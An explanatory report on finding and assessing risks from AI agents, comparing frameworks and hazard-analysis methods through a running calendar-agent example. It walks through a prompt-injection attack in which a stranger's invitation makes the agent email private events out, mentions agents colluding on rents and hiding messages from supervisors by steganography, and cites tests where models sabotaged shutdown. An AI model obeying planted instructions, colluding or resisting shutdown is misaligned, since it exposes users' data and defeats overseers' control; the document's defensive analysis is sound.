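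Miscoordination occurs when agents meant to work together act on incompatible assumptions. In one of the institute's examples, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a damaged substation is now "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail but cannot yet carry a full load. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use electricity as normal. Thousands of people switch on their appliances at once and the substation fails again, causing a worse blackout. Testing either agent alone might reveal nothing wrong, since each used the word in the usual sense for its field.

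Agents can miscoordinate even when they understand every message. For example, a forecasting agent predicts that demand for old games consoles will rise by 300%. A stock agent orders huge numbers, assuming prices will stay the same. A pricing agent receives the same forecast and raises prices by 250%, so customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive. Either decision might have made sense if the other agent had changed nothing, but neither agent considered how the other would respond to the forecast.

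Conformity bias, like the use of shared models, may keep agents from catching one another's mistakes. One agent states a mistaken view confidently, a second agrees, and their agreement puts more pressure on a third. The group can reach a firm consensus on a claim that no member was confident about at the start.

### Conflict and collusion

Agents that understand one another can still cause harm if their goals differ. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. At the property company, a tenant might complain about a broken boiler. The support agent promises $300, but the revenue agent blocks the payment because its limit is $200. When the tenant complains again, the support agent makes another promise, because its target is the number of complaints it closes. Both agents meet their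 targets, but the tenant does not get the refund.

Collusion is the opposite problem, because the agents' behaviour fits together too well for other people's good. Suppose two property companies use agents that check each other's advertised rents every hour:

1. One agent lowers its rents to attract tenants.
2. The other matches the cut within the hour, so the first company gains few tenants and earns less from each.
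3. After several rounds like this, both agents have evidence that cutting rents does not pay, and they stop doing it.
4. Rents settle above the level that competition would have produced, and tenants pay the difference.

Nobody told the agents to collude, and they never exchanged messages. Human landlords could do the same, but they would react more slowly and miss more of each other's changes, so by the test, agents enlarge this risk. The risk also predates agents built on language models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes a case study of algorithmic collusion in the German petrol market. IMDA describes research on this risk in agents built on language models as still under way.

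Agents that can exchange messages have further ways to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026), summarising the same work on multi-agent risks, mentions steganography, the hiding of a message inside innocent-looking content, so that a supervisor could read the whole conversation and miss the hidden message.

A company would struggle to find this risk by testing its own agent, because the agent would appear only to be setting profitable rents. The tenants harmed are non-interacting parties, and many of them rent from the other company.

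Chan and colleagues cite a report that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the US. A ban on communication between agents would not prevent this kind of harm, because it can come from one algorithm that many landlords share.

### Agent sprawl

Agent sprawl is uncontrolled growth in the number of agents in an organisation that does not manage them centrally. At the property company, the repairs, accounts and marketing teams might each build agents without anyone keeping a list. The employee who built the repairs agent could then leave, while the agent keeps its access to tenants' records. A year later, the accounts team might introduce a newer agent that sends the repairs agent requests in a format it misreads.

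At this point sprawl is only a hazard, because nobody has suffered a loss. Harm follows if the old agent mistakes a query about a heating repair for a cancellation, or if an attacker finds its forgotten password. Sprawl also prolongs the harm, because staff must first work out which agent is responsible and who has the authority to switch it off. IMDA mentions the difficulty of tracing where agents came from and the incompatibility of old and new ones.

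### How far the dispute is about words

IMDA holds that "the risks themselves are familiar" because agents are software built on language models. They inherit the weaknesses of software, such as SQL injection (in which an attacker smuggles database commands into ordinary input), and those of language models, such as hallucination and bias. The new components, which are planning, tools and protocols, change how these weaknesses appear. An agent that hallucinates while planning can produce a plan that contradicts the user's request. An agent that hallucinates while using tools can call a tool that does not exist or give the right tool the wrong input. Protocols are the standard ways agents connect to tools and to each other, and a company may use one to connect its agent to an untrusted server that copies users' data.

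Others argue that autonomy creates distinct risks. Chan and colleagues made an early version of this argument, focusing mainly on harms to society. They expected harms to build up slowly from many minor decisions. They also expected people to lose collective control, either because separate groups each hand over a few more decisions to AI systems or because power concentrates among those who build them. Finally, they expected harms that nobody had yet identified, from abilities that developers did not plan.

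The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, took a similar position in February 2026 in its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, which extends NIST's framework to agents. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), a trade-press article, the Profile has seven categories of risk. The article describes six:

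| Category | Examples of what agents add |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Feedback loops amplify bias, and some people have access to better agents than others. |
| Privacy and security | Agents leak data from memory, and malicious prompts spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. |
| Misinformation | Other agents reuse one agent's false output. |
| Malicious use | Agents automate several stages of a cyberattack, a fraud or a biological threat. |
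| Human-computer interaction | People rely too much on agents that seem human, and find their behaviour hard to contest. |
| Loss of control | Agents act faster than monitors can respond, undermine shutdown, or obtain resources and spread. |

Most of these headings would suit a list for chatbots, and only the examples are specific to agents. Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, a notice for the launch event, acknowledges that agents present many of the same risks as other advanced AI systems, while IMDA added a section on systemic and multi-agent risks in version 1.5. Much of the dispute is about words. IMDA is mostly referring to the underlying weakness or the type of harm when it calls a risk familiar, whereas the Berkeley researchers are mostly referring to the mechanism when they call a risk distinct. If a prompt injection makes an agent send out tenants'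 bank details, the loss is familiar but the route is new, and a full risk statement would record both.

The Five Eyes guidance advises organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, on the grounds that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems. It also warns that agents may deceive their operators or develop abilities that nobody designed.

Even once the wording is settled, there is still disagreement about whether a team can find every risk by checking each component for known weaknesses. For systems with several agents, it probably can't. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that some risks arise only when agents work together, and that tests of single agents cannot predict them. The substation example supports this, although it is hypothetical. IMDA says that researchers are still studying how far multi-agent risks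 differ in kind, but accepts that testing each agent individually cannot predict some behaviour of the whole system.

Loss of control is also hard to call a familiar risk. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), which criticises the Profile's safeguards, the Profile cites evidence that models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms in 79 of 100 tests. This shows that some models can resist shutdown, but not how often an agent would do so in ordinary use. IMDA's heading "unauthorised actions" would technically cover such behaviour, but a team reading it would be more likely to think of a missing approval than of an agent that disables its own off switch.

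### How existing frameworks cover agents

A team that looks for agent-specific risks in the usual standards will find few. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, compared the categories used by Eticas, an AI auditing company, with 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. Their agentic category covers autonomous actions, tool use and interaction between agents. Here are the counts for that category and three others:

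| Eticas category | Close or exact match | Weaker match only | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and confidentiality | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Security and misuse | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Agentic AI | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Environmental impact | 4 | 0 | 14 |

Agent risks have only five close matches, though environmental impact has even fewer. Three of the five are with frameworks that were created for agents or include controls specific to them: AIUC-1, the Cloud Security Alliance's agentic profile and OWASP's list of the ten main risks for agentic applications. The EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework have only weaker matches, and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, has none.

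Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the gap to timing. Laws and standards take years to negotiate, while agents came into use over roughly 18 months. They write that all the frameworks with direct coverage date from 2025 or later, but in their table they also rate AIR 2024, a taxonomy of risks drawn from regulations and company policies, as a close match. Timing is still a plausible explanation for the binding rules, which were all complete by the time agents became common.

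The counts probably overstate how well the frameworks cover agent risks. A framework counts as a close match if it corresponds to any one subcategory, so it could cover tool use and ignore interaction between agents. The company's own auditors also made the comparison by hand, and the paper treats the results as tentative. But a framework with no match for agents may still help with existing risks that agents enlarge. Most of the 18 frameworks address privacy, for example, which is relevant when an agent leaks tenants' bank details. The gap mainly affects risks that arise only when agents use tools or interact with other agents.

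*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) reports that US banking regulators issued guidance on managing model risk in April 2026 that explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank could therefore follow the guidance in full without assessing its agents.

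## Methods for finding risks, and tests of whether the list is complete

Because most published frameworks contain little about agents, a team has to find many of its agent's risks itself. Safety engineers developed systematic methods for finding risks long before AI agents existed. These methods have different starting points, so they tend to reveal different risks. The differences are easiest to see when all the methods are applied to one small agent.

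Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe an agent that resolves clashes in its user's calendar. One tool lists events with their details, a second changes an event, and a third sends email. If a new appointment clashes with a meeting, the agent moves the meeting and writes to the people attending. (Doshi and colleagues analysed this agent with STPA and data tracing. The other examples below are illustrations.)

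### FMEA: part by part

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe how hospitals use it:

1. Choose a process, usually a high-risk one.
2. Assemble a team from several disciplines.
3. Draw a flowchart and list the ways each step could fail, with causes and effects.
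4. Score each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores.
5. Recommend actions.

The output is a table of failures. For the calendar agent, it might include these:

| Part | Failure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads "move it to 3" as 3 a.m. | Nobody attends the meeting. |
| Event list | Times out, and the agent assumes the afternoon is free | The user has two meetings at once. |
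| Email tool | Drops one address without reporting an error | One person waits in an empty room. |

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts FMEA to AI by also looking for failures that start in data, human procedures, attacks or governance. It records an observable signal and a control for each failure. This helps because a flowchart of the calendar agent would probably omit the person who should receive an alert when an email fails.

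FMEA is weaker on failures that involve several components. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), which analysed 385 faults from 40 software projects, found that failures in agentic systems rarely stay within one component. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents for an early-stage audit system whose components did not yet work together properly. Their monitors could not distinguish these documents from clean ones, because the faulty connections between components hid the difference. A list of single-task errors would be of little use for such a system until its connections were fixed.

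The multiplied scores have the same weakness as other products of ordinal ratings, so the list of failures is more useful than the ranking. The list takes time to produce. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study in children's hospital care, staff proposed 19 assessments in six months and completed eight. Lack of time prevented seven of the other 11.

### HAZOP: guide words

The process industries have used hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) since the 1970s. As *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) explains, a team divides the system into nodes, each with a function, and lists the attributes of each node. It then combines the attributes with guide words such as "no" or "more". Each combination suggests a deviation from what the designers intended, and the team discusses whether it could happen and what would follow. Here are six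 for the node that emails attendees:

| Guide word | Attribute | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Sending | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody. |
| More | Recipients | It writes to the whole department. |
| Part of | Content | It gives the new day but not the new time. |
| As well as | Content | It adds that the user has a medical appointment. |
| Early | Timing | It writes before the user has agreed to the change. |
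| Other than | Recipients | It writes to a different Bob. |

With the guide words, a team considers cases that it might otherwise skip, but the number of cases grows quickly. Three tools with four attributes each and seven guide words give 84 combinations. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns about this growth and says that a vague boundary or poorly chosen guide words can make the results questionable. There is no systematic way to adapt the words to a new field, so the results depend heavily on the analysts.

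HAZOP also assumes that problems arise only from deviations. Suppose the calendar agent's designers told it to protect managers' time, so it always moves junior staff's meetings, often into the evening. An employee who has to pick up their children suffers every week, even though the agent has not deviated from its design.

### STPA: unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) works downwards from the events a team wants to prevent, as *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* explains. Its main steps are:

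1. List the losses that must not occur.
2. List the hazards that could lead to each loss.
3. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, and list the control actions. For an agent, these include its tool calls.
4. Find the circumstances in which each action would be unsafe. The controller might fail to act, act when it should not, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or too late.
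5. Write a constraint that rules out each unsafe action.

The first two steps can produce a fairly short list. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, on a form of radiotherapy, lists four losses and twelve hazards. It links the hazard "Incorrect patient is treated" to two losses, harm to the patient and damage to the department's reputation.

For agents, Doshi and colleagues add a first step, which is to list the people affected, directly or indirectly, and what each of them values. The user of the calendar agent values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at a meeting value timely notice, so another loss is hearing about a change too late. This step helps with writing risk statements because each loss is already linked to the people it harms.

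In one example, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues. Nobody attacks the agent, and all three tools work. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* notes that engineers created STPA partly for accidents like this, in which the parts work but interact unsafely.

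Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from the losses. Emails must leave out private information unless the user explicitly authorises sharing it, and the agent must promptly tell all attendees about a change. An agent that never sent email would meet the first requirement but break the second, so a team that considered only the user could easily choose a bad solution.

In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), people who used STPA scored 12% higher on effectiveness than those who used FMEA, but took 22 minutes longer on average. Other comparisons are less clear. According to *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, researchers who applied STPA, HAZOP, FMEA and a fourth method to automatic car brakes found advantages and disadvantages in all of them. STPA's main weakness is that an omission in the first step carries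 through to the end. If nobody lists junior staff among the people affected, the later steps are unlikely to uncover the evening meetings.

### Threat modelling and data tracing

In threat modelling, a team starts by listing what attackers might want. It then maps how data moves through the system, marks where untrusted data enters, and checks each flow against a list of threats. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* mentions two common aids. Microsoft's STRIDE is a checklist of six threats (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege), and attack trees break an attacker's goal down into steps.

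Suppose that anyone can send the calendar agent's user an invitation. A stranger sends one with hidden text telling the agent to email the week's events to an outside address:

1. The invitation enters the calendar with the stranger's text in its description.
2. The event list returns this text together with the user's private events.
3. The model reads everything as one input and follows the stranger's instruction.
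4. The email tool sends the private events to the stranger.

Each tool works normally, so analyzing the tools one by one could easily miss the attack. Doshi and colleagues cite a similar real case on the software platform GitHub, where planted instructions made an agent read private files and publish their contents.

Data tracing attaches labels to information so that a program can follow it. In Doshi and colleagues' proposal, labels record whether data is confidential, whether a tool's output is trustworthy and what each tool can do. Information derived from private data is at least as private as the original. A rule can then stop the email tool from sending an event's details to anyone not attending it. The rule applies to both the accidental email about the medical appointment and the attack, because it does not depend on why the agent sent the data.

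The model is the difficult part because once an invitation is in its input, the invitation could influence everything the agent does afterwards. A program that treats all later output as untrusted will flag almost every email, while one that estimates which text influenced the output may be wrong. Assigning labels also takes work, and the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting tools to agents, has only a few optional labels.

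### What the four methods find

| Method | Input | Output | Most likely to find in the calendar agent | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A list of parts or steps | Failures, causes and effects | The email tool drops an address. | Harm from parts that work but interact badly |
| HAZOP | Nodes, attributes and guide words | Deviations from the design | The agent writes to a different Bob. | Harm from the design itself |
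| STPA | People affected, losses and a map of control | Unsafe actions and constraints | The agent tells colleagues about the appointment. | Losses nobody listed at the start |
| Threat modelling and data tracing | Attackers' aims and a map of data flows | Attack paths and forbidden flows | A stranger's invitation steals private events. | Harm with no attacker and no forbidden flow |

HAZOP also finds the email about the appointment, through the guide word "as well as", but it does not show how the information got there. For an agent that reads outside material, a team with little time would probably do best to start with STPA's list of affected people and then trace untrusted data. These two steps identify the harmed party and much of the mechanism for a risk statement. The team could then apply guide words to the tools that can do the most damage.

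### Enumeration in the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework

A team can also list combinations mechanically. In the framework that *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* introduces, every risk in the register must start from an element of the system, involve a failure mode and lead to at least one impact category:

| Field | Options |
|---|---|
| Element | 4 components (model, tools, instructions, memory), 3 aspects of design (architecture, access controls, monitoring) and 13 capabilities, such as searching the web or running code |
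| Failure mode | The agent fails by itself, somebody manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. |
| Impact category | 4 for security (such as data or infrastructure) and 5 for safety (such as discriminatory content or misrepresentation) |

This gives 20 × 3 × 9 = 540 combinations. None of the examples above involved memory, but if the calendar agent keeps notes between sessions, the combination "memory, manipulation, misrepresentation" might prompt a team to consider an invitation that plants a false note, and the agent then tells people for weeks that its user has left the company.

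Users of the framework are supposed to remove combinations that make no sense. Its example is a tool or resource malfunction in the instructions, but a faulty server that loads last year's instructions seems to fit that description. A team should write down why it removed a combination so that others can object.

The framework also suggests keeping only risks that academic research or industry case studies support. This keeps speculation out of the register, and a real case makes a risk easier to explain to managers. However, the rule favours risks that somebody has already studied. For example, when an agent's working text becomes too long, the system may summarise it and drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, this has led agents to take destructive actions in real incidents. A team considering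 memory failures might have identified this risk before the first case was published, but under this rule they would have had to delete it. It would be better to record the evidence for each risk and keep unsupported risks on a separate list for regular review.

A later step removes even more risks. In the paper's example of a web research agent, 38 risks from the draft register apply, but only 10 remain after the company drops those that score below 3 out of 5 for impact or below 4 for likelihood. This rule would drop even a catastrophic risk if its likelihood were 3. The remaining list also needs checking against the system, because at least three of the ten risk numbers belong to capabilities that the example agent does not have, such as controlling a computer's mouse and keyboard. Somebody may have renumbered the register, which would explain the mismatch.

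### Generating risks with a language model

In 2023, *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) proposed that analysts ask a model questions such as whether a given condition could contribute to a hazard. People would review the answers, so the model would not always have to be right. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a model on a much larger scale to find risks from agents at work:

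1. They took 2,078 computer-based job tasks from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations.
2. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for up to five risks per task. The prompt covered the agent's technical abilities, its interaction with people, and wider effects. This produced 8,356 scenarios.
3. They asked 45 workers in ten jobs to rate a sample, and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate every scenario.
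4. They added 233 observed cases, made up of 222 incidents from public databases and 11 failures from a test of live agents.
5. They sorted the scenarios into Li and colleagues' categories for generative AI and added new categories for those that did not fit.

The result has 15 categories. Erroneous actions, such as misreading data or giving wrong advice, account for 30.6% of the generated scenarios. Capability erosion, in which workers lose skills or stop checking the agent's output, accounts for 21.3%. In 97% of the erosion scenarios, the agent helps a worker instead of replacing one. An FMEA of the agent would be unlikely to find this risk, because no part of the agent fails. La Malfa and colleagues point out that these percentages describe what the model wrote, not how often the risks occur in real workplaces.

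The workers rated the scenarios 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility on average. They produced 450 ratings, but workers with the same job all rated the same ten scenarios, so the ratings cover about 100 scenarios, or 1.2% of the total.

Gemini's average was higher, at 4.81. Using a judge from another company was sensible, since models tend to favour their own output. La Malfa and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate 370 scenarios again, and its plausibility ratings matched Gemini's in 98.9% of cases when grouped as positive, neutral or negative. But almost every rating was positive, and two judges that approved everything would agree just as often, so the result is only weak evidence that either judge could recognise a bad scenario.

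Plausibility ratings also cannot show which risks the generator left out. The observed cases revealed a missing category, geopolitical and security risks, which none of the 8,356 generated scenarios covered. This may be partly because the prompt asked about one job task at a time. The model seems most useful for reminding a team of risks that are well known elsewhere. Gemini rated the scenarios only 1.80 out of 5 for originality, while workers rated them 2.96.

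An analysis tool built on a language model can itself go wrong. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and finds, for example, that somebody could tamper with a system's description to steer the analysis, or that a tool could email its report before anyone had resolved the errors. A team should at least keep the prompt, the model version and the original output, so that others can check how it arrived at the list.

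### Complete entries and a complete list

Anyone can check whether a risk statement is complete by reading it to see if it names a harmed party, a mechanism and a scale. Checking whether the whole list is complete requires looking for risks that are not on it. For example, a reader could not tell from ten excellent statements about the calendar agent's emails that nobody had considered its memory.

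Complete entries can still help expose some gaps. If every entry names the user as the harmed party, a reader will notice that outsiders are missing. Checking every cell of a grid also helps, but only with risks that fit the grid. The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework has no element for the skills of the people who use an agent, so a team could work through all 540 of its combinations without thinking of capability erosion.

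### Comparison with other lists

One way to test whether a list of risks is complete is to compare it with other lists. La Malfa and colleagues looked for their categories in ten existing risk classifications. None of the ten fully covered operational failures or strategic failures, and only two fully covered erroneous actions. This suggests that a company using one of those classifications should look for workplace risks beyond those it lists.

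The comparison does not show that La Malfa and colleagues' new list is complete, because they checked only whether the older lists contained their categories. To find gaps in their own list, they would have had to check whether it contained each older category. Agreement between lists can also be misleading when one builds on another, as theirs builds on Li and colleagues' categories.

Safety benchmarks are another useful comparison, because they show which risks researchers test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compares 40 benchmarks with ten risk categories. Its first author made the initial assignments. The largest gaps are often within categories that seem well covered:

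| Risk category | Benchmarks that focus on it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents together | 9 | All use isolated test environments and restricted tools. |
| Memory | 7 | None tests whether safety instructions survive when the system summarises its working text. |
| Privacy | 6 | All test privacy together with another risk. |
| Effects on the environment around the agent | 3 | They concern robots in households, with hardly anything on digital services. |
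| Robustness | 0 | Seven touch on it, but none focuses on errors that build up over a plan or on consistent behaviour when the wording changes. |

Most benchmarks also test for danger from outside the agent. In 17 of the 40, the pressure comes from a malicious user or the environment, and in nine it comes from other agents. Only six test the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown.

A company can't assume that an agent that did well in some risk categories is also safe in one nobody has tested. When researchers ran twelve models on four benchmarks, the rankings were almost unrelated, with an agreement score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 was among the safest models when users asked for harmful actions, with an unsafe score of 0.04, while Grok 4.20 was the least safe, at 0.74. On AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, GPT-5.4 had the worst possible score, 1.00, and Grok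 4.20 had the best of the twelve, 0.40. Results differed even between the two prompt-injection benchmarks, since planted instructions never succeeded against GPT-5.4 on the other one, InjecAgent.

### Independent teams

If a method finds nearly all the important risks, two teams working separately should produce similar lists. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) tested this at a London service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, worked from the same diagram of the service. One group spent six hours using a form of FMEA, and the other spent two hours using a method based on "what if" questions.

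| | "What if" group | FMEA group |
|---|---|---|
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other group | 11 | 14 |
| Not found by the other group | 33 | 42 |

The risks that only one group found were not all minor. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it wanted to analyse further. The other group found five of these in part and missed the other seven.

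Potts and colleagues estimated the total number of risks with a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. If partial matches count as half, the FMEA group found about 37% of the other group's risks. If it also found 37% of all risks, the total would be 72 ÷ 0.37, or about 195. A slightly corrected formula gave 190. Together the groups found about 110 different risks, which would leave around 80 that neither had found.

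That estimate is very rough, because the formula assumes that the groups worked independently and that all risks were equally easy to find. It will be too low if some risks are obvious to everybody, since the groups will overlap more, and too high if the two methods lead people to different kinds of risk, since they will overlap less. But any correction seems unlikely to bring the total down to 61 or 72. A company could run the same test on its own agent by giving two groups the same description and keeping them apart until both had finished.

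### Incidents that fit no entry

Incident reports can also expose gaps in a list. Two hospital teams used FMEA to study the use of two antibiotics, and Shebl and colleagues compared their results with 22 reported incidents involving the same drugs. Nine of the incidents were types that neither team had listed. Seven of these were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem. The incidents had happened before the teams met, so the teams could probably have filled the gap by reading the hospital's own reports.

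A team with an agent can check its list of risks against incidents in its logs and in public records, although many harms never reach such records. If an incident fits no entry, the team needs to add one. Vague entries weaken this test, because an entry such as "system failure" will fit almost any incident.

In La Malfa and colleagues' usability study, 26 workers sorted 130 risks using three taxonomies, with the option to say that no category fitted. They found a category for at least 96% of the risks with each taxonomy. But with *The AI Risk Repository*, 52% of the answers went into one broad category for safety problems, failures and limitations, so a high match rate can be misleading. A team should therefore check whether the entry that matches an incident describes its mechanism and the harmed party, and add a new entry if it doesn't.

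### Why no test can prove that nothing is missing

All three tests compare the list with something else people have written down, which may have the same gap. At the warfarin service, the diagram covered only what the service controlled. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key problem, but both groups' lists largely omitted it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinics took blood samples.

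Even a long run of incidents that all fit existing entries is limited evidence that the list is complete. If the next 50 incidents all fit, the true share that would not fit could still be as high as about 6%, because at that rate 50 incidents in a row would all fit about once in 22 tries (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). This upper limit holds only while the agent and its surroundings stay the same, since a new tool or permission can create risks that no earlier incident could have revealed.

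Mathematical proof can't show that the list is complete either. Doshi and colleagues described a calendar agent in Alloy, a program that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without any rules, Alloy quickly found a way for private data to leak into an email. With the rules, it confirmed that no such leak was possible with the given tools. This proof is much stronger evidence than a test on examples, but it covers only the hazards the researchers had written down and assumes that the data is labeled correctly. It could not have found the junior employee's evening meetings, because nobody had described them as a hazard.

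A team can state what its list covers by recording the agent's version and tools, the methods used and anything left out of scope. Potts and colleagues recommend writing down out-of-scope issues and reviewing them regularly. In their FMEA group, someone raised patients' understanding of their treatment, which earlier work had identified as a central safety issue. The group set this issue aside because it did not fit the structure of the process, and it never reached the final list.

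## Catastrophic and society-wide harm

No AI agent has yet caused a catastrophe, so incident records are of little help in checking a list of possible ones. The lack of precedent also makes every part of a risk statement harder to write when a team considers harm to a whole population or to humanity.

### What changes at this scale

Suppose that all the grid operators in a country of 60 million people use copies of one agent to balance the supply of electricity with demand (the country and its figures are invented). Because the copies share their flaws, they could all fail together. Three kinds of failure could cost lives:

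| Failure | Chance per year | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fault lasting a few hours | 1 in 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Regional blackout | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| National winter blackout lasting weeks | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 |

The national blackout accounts for 83% of the expected deaths, but the chance of seeing even one in 50 years is about 1 in 2,000. The operators would see about five local faults over the same period, so they could become very good at preventing local faults while learning almost nothing about national blackouts.

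The causal chain is also longer. The agent's logs might show why it disconnected a power station, but most of the deaths would come later, after water pumps, telephones and hospital generators had stopped. No single organisation can observe all of these links.

In a national power cut, describing the harmed party as "everybody in the country" is accurate but hides the fact that people on home ventilators would be in danger within hours. A country without power can also borrow engineers and generators from its neighbours, while no outside help would be available if the harm affected all of humanity.

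The word "catastrophic" has no agreed meaning. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026) cites two definitions. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would not have occurred without the AI model. The regional blackout would be large enough for California's definition but not for Anthropic's. Even the national blackout would be too small to count as "catastrophic" on the MIT AI Incident Tracker's scale, which requires more than a million deaths.

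### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the chance of a rare event from the chances of the smaller events that lead to it. Engineers in the nuclear industry use it to work out which sequences of failures could damage a reactor's core, and where an extra safety measure would help most. They can do this without a long record of damaged cores because they know a fair amount about how often pumps and valves fail.

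An AI model does not divide into parts with known failure rates. It may also find new ways to fail, for example through specification gaming. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Their version of PRA has three main stages:

1. Hazard analysis by system aspect. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) and the areas of life it could affect. For the grid agent, one affordance is permission to disconnect a district. The assessors ask what harm each aspect could lead to, so they do not depend on a list of familiar dangers.
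2. Pathway modelling. They trace causal chains from these aspects to harm in society, working in both directions. For the grid, they could work forwards from the permission to disconnect a district and backwards from a national blackout.
3. Estimation with recorded uncertainty. They break each scenario into parts and place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, with the help of reference examples. They also write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate.

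A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. Both theory and testing inform the estimates. For example, a theoretical model might identify a way for a system to gain unauthorised access to sensitive data, and tests would show how often it works. The results can also change the model and suggest further tests.

The written assumptions are perhaps the most valuable part. If a later test shows that an assumption was false, another assessor can find every estimate that relied on it.

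Like any list of risks, the report card leaves out pathways that nobody thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving a large margin for them in the estimates, but no calculation can determine how large it should be.

### One pathway in numbers

Here is one way the national blackout could happen, with invented probabilities. Each figure assumes that all the earlier steps have already occurred.

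| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| During a given year, an update gives the agent a flaw that appears only in extreme cold. | 0.1 |
| Tests miss the flaw. | 0.2 |
| Extreme cold arrives before anybody corrects it. | 0.1 |
| Staff fail to take control by hand in time. | 0.05 |
| The blackout spreads across the country and lasts for weeks. | 0.1 |

The probability of the whole pathway is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 per year.

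The fourth figure assumes that staff will notice the problem. Suppose an engineer then points out that the screens in the control room get their data from the agent. A flawed agent could show the staff a healthy grid until the lights went out, so the assessors raise the figure from 0.05 to 0.5. The result rises to 1 in 10,000 per year, and the expected deaths from 1 to 10. Because the steps are multiplied together, a tenfold change in any of them changes the result tenfold. (The second step could not rise that much, since a probability cannot exceed 1.)

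Every figure is uncertain. If each could be off by a factor of three, and all the errors went the same way, the true answer could be anywhere from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 24 million. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the result would still typically be off by a factor of about 12 (3 to the power of √5). A reasonable summary would be "roughly between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million".

A tenfold change may also make little difference to the overall risk. If a cyberattack had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the same blackout, correcting the fourth figure would raise the total by only about 9%. The assessors would then do better to spend their time on the cyberattack.

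Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of the whole debate over "p(doom)", the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, but recommends examining the actual pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions and mathematics behind figures that seem precise. A table of steps makes this possible, because a critic can replace the 0.05 and recalculate. The article also argues that new risks will probably look more like old ones than people generally acknowledge. That is true of much of this pathway, since a conventional program with the same flaw could cause the same blackout.

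### AI-driven, AI-enabled and sociotechnical routes

The national blackout would be a terrible disaster, but it would leave most of the world untouched. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine what would have to happen for AI to contribute to one of three far worse outcomes:

- Human extinction, in which every living human has died.
- Irreversible collapse, in which some people may survive but can never preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
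- Permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on in comfort but lose any real influence over civilisation's future, with no realistic way to regain it.

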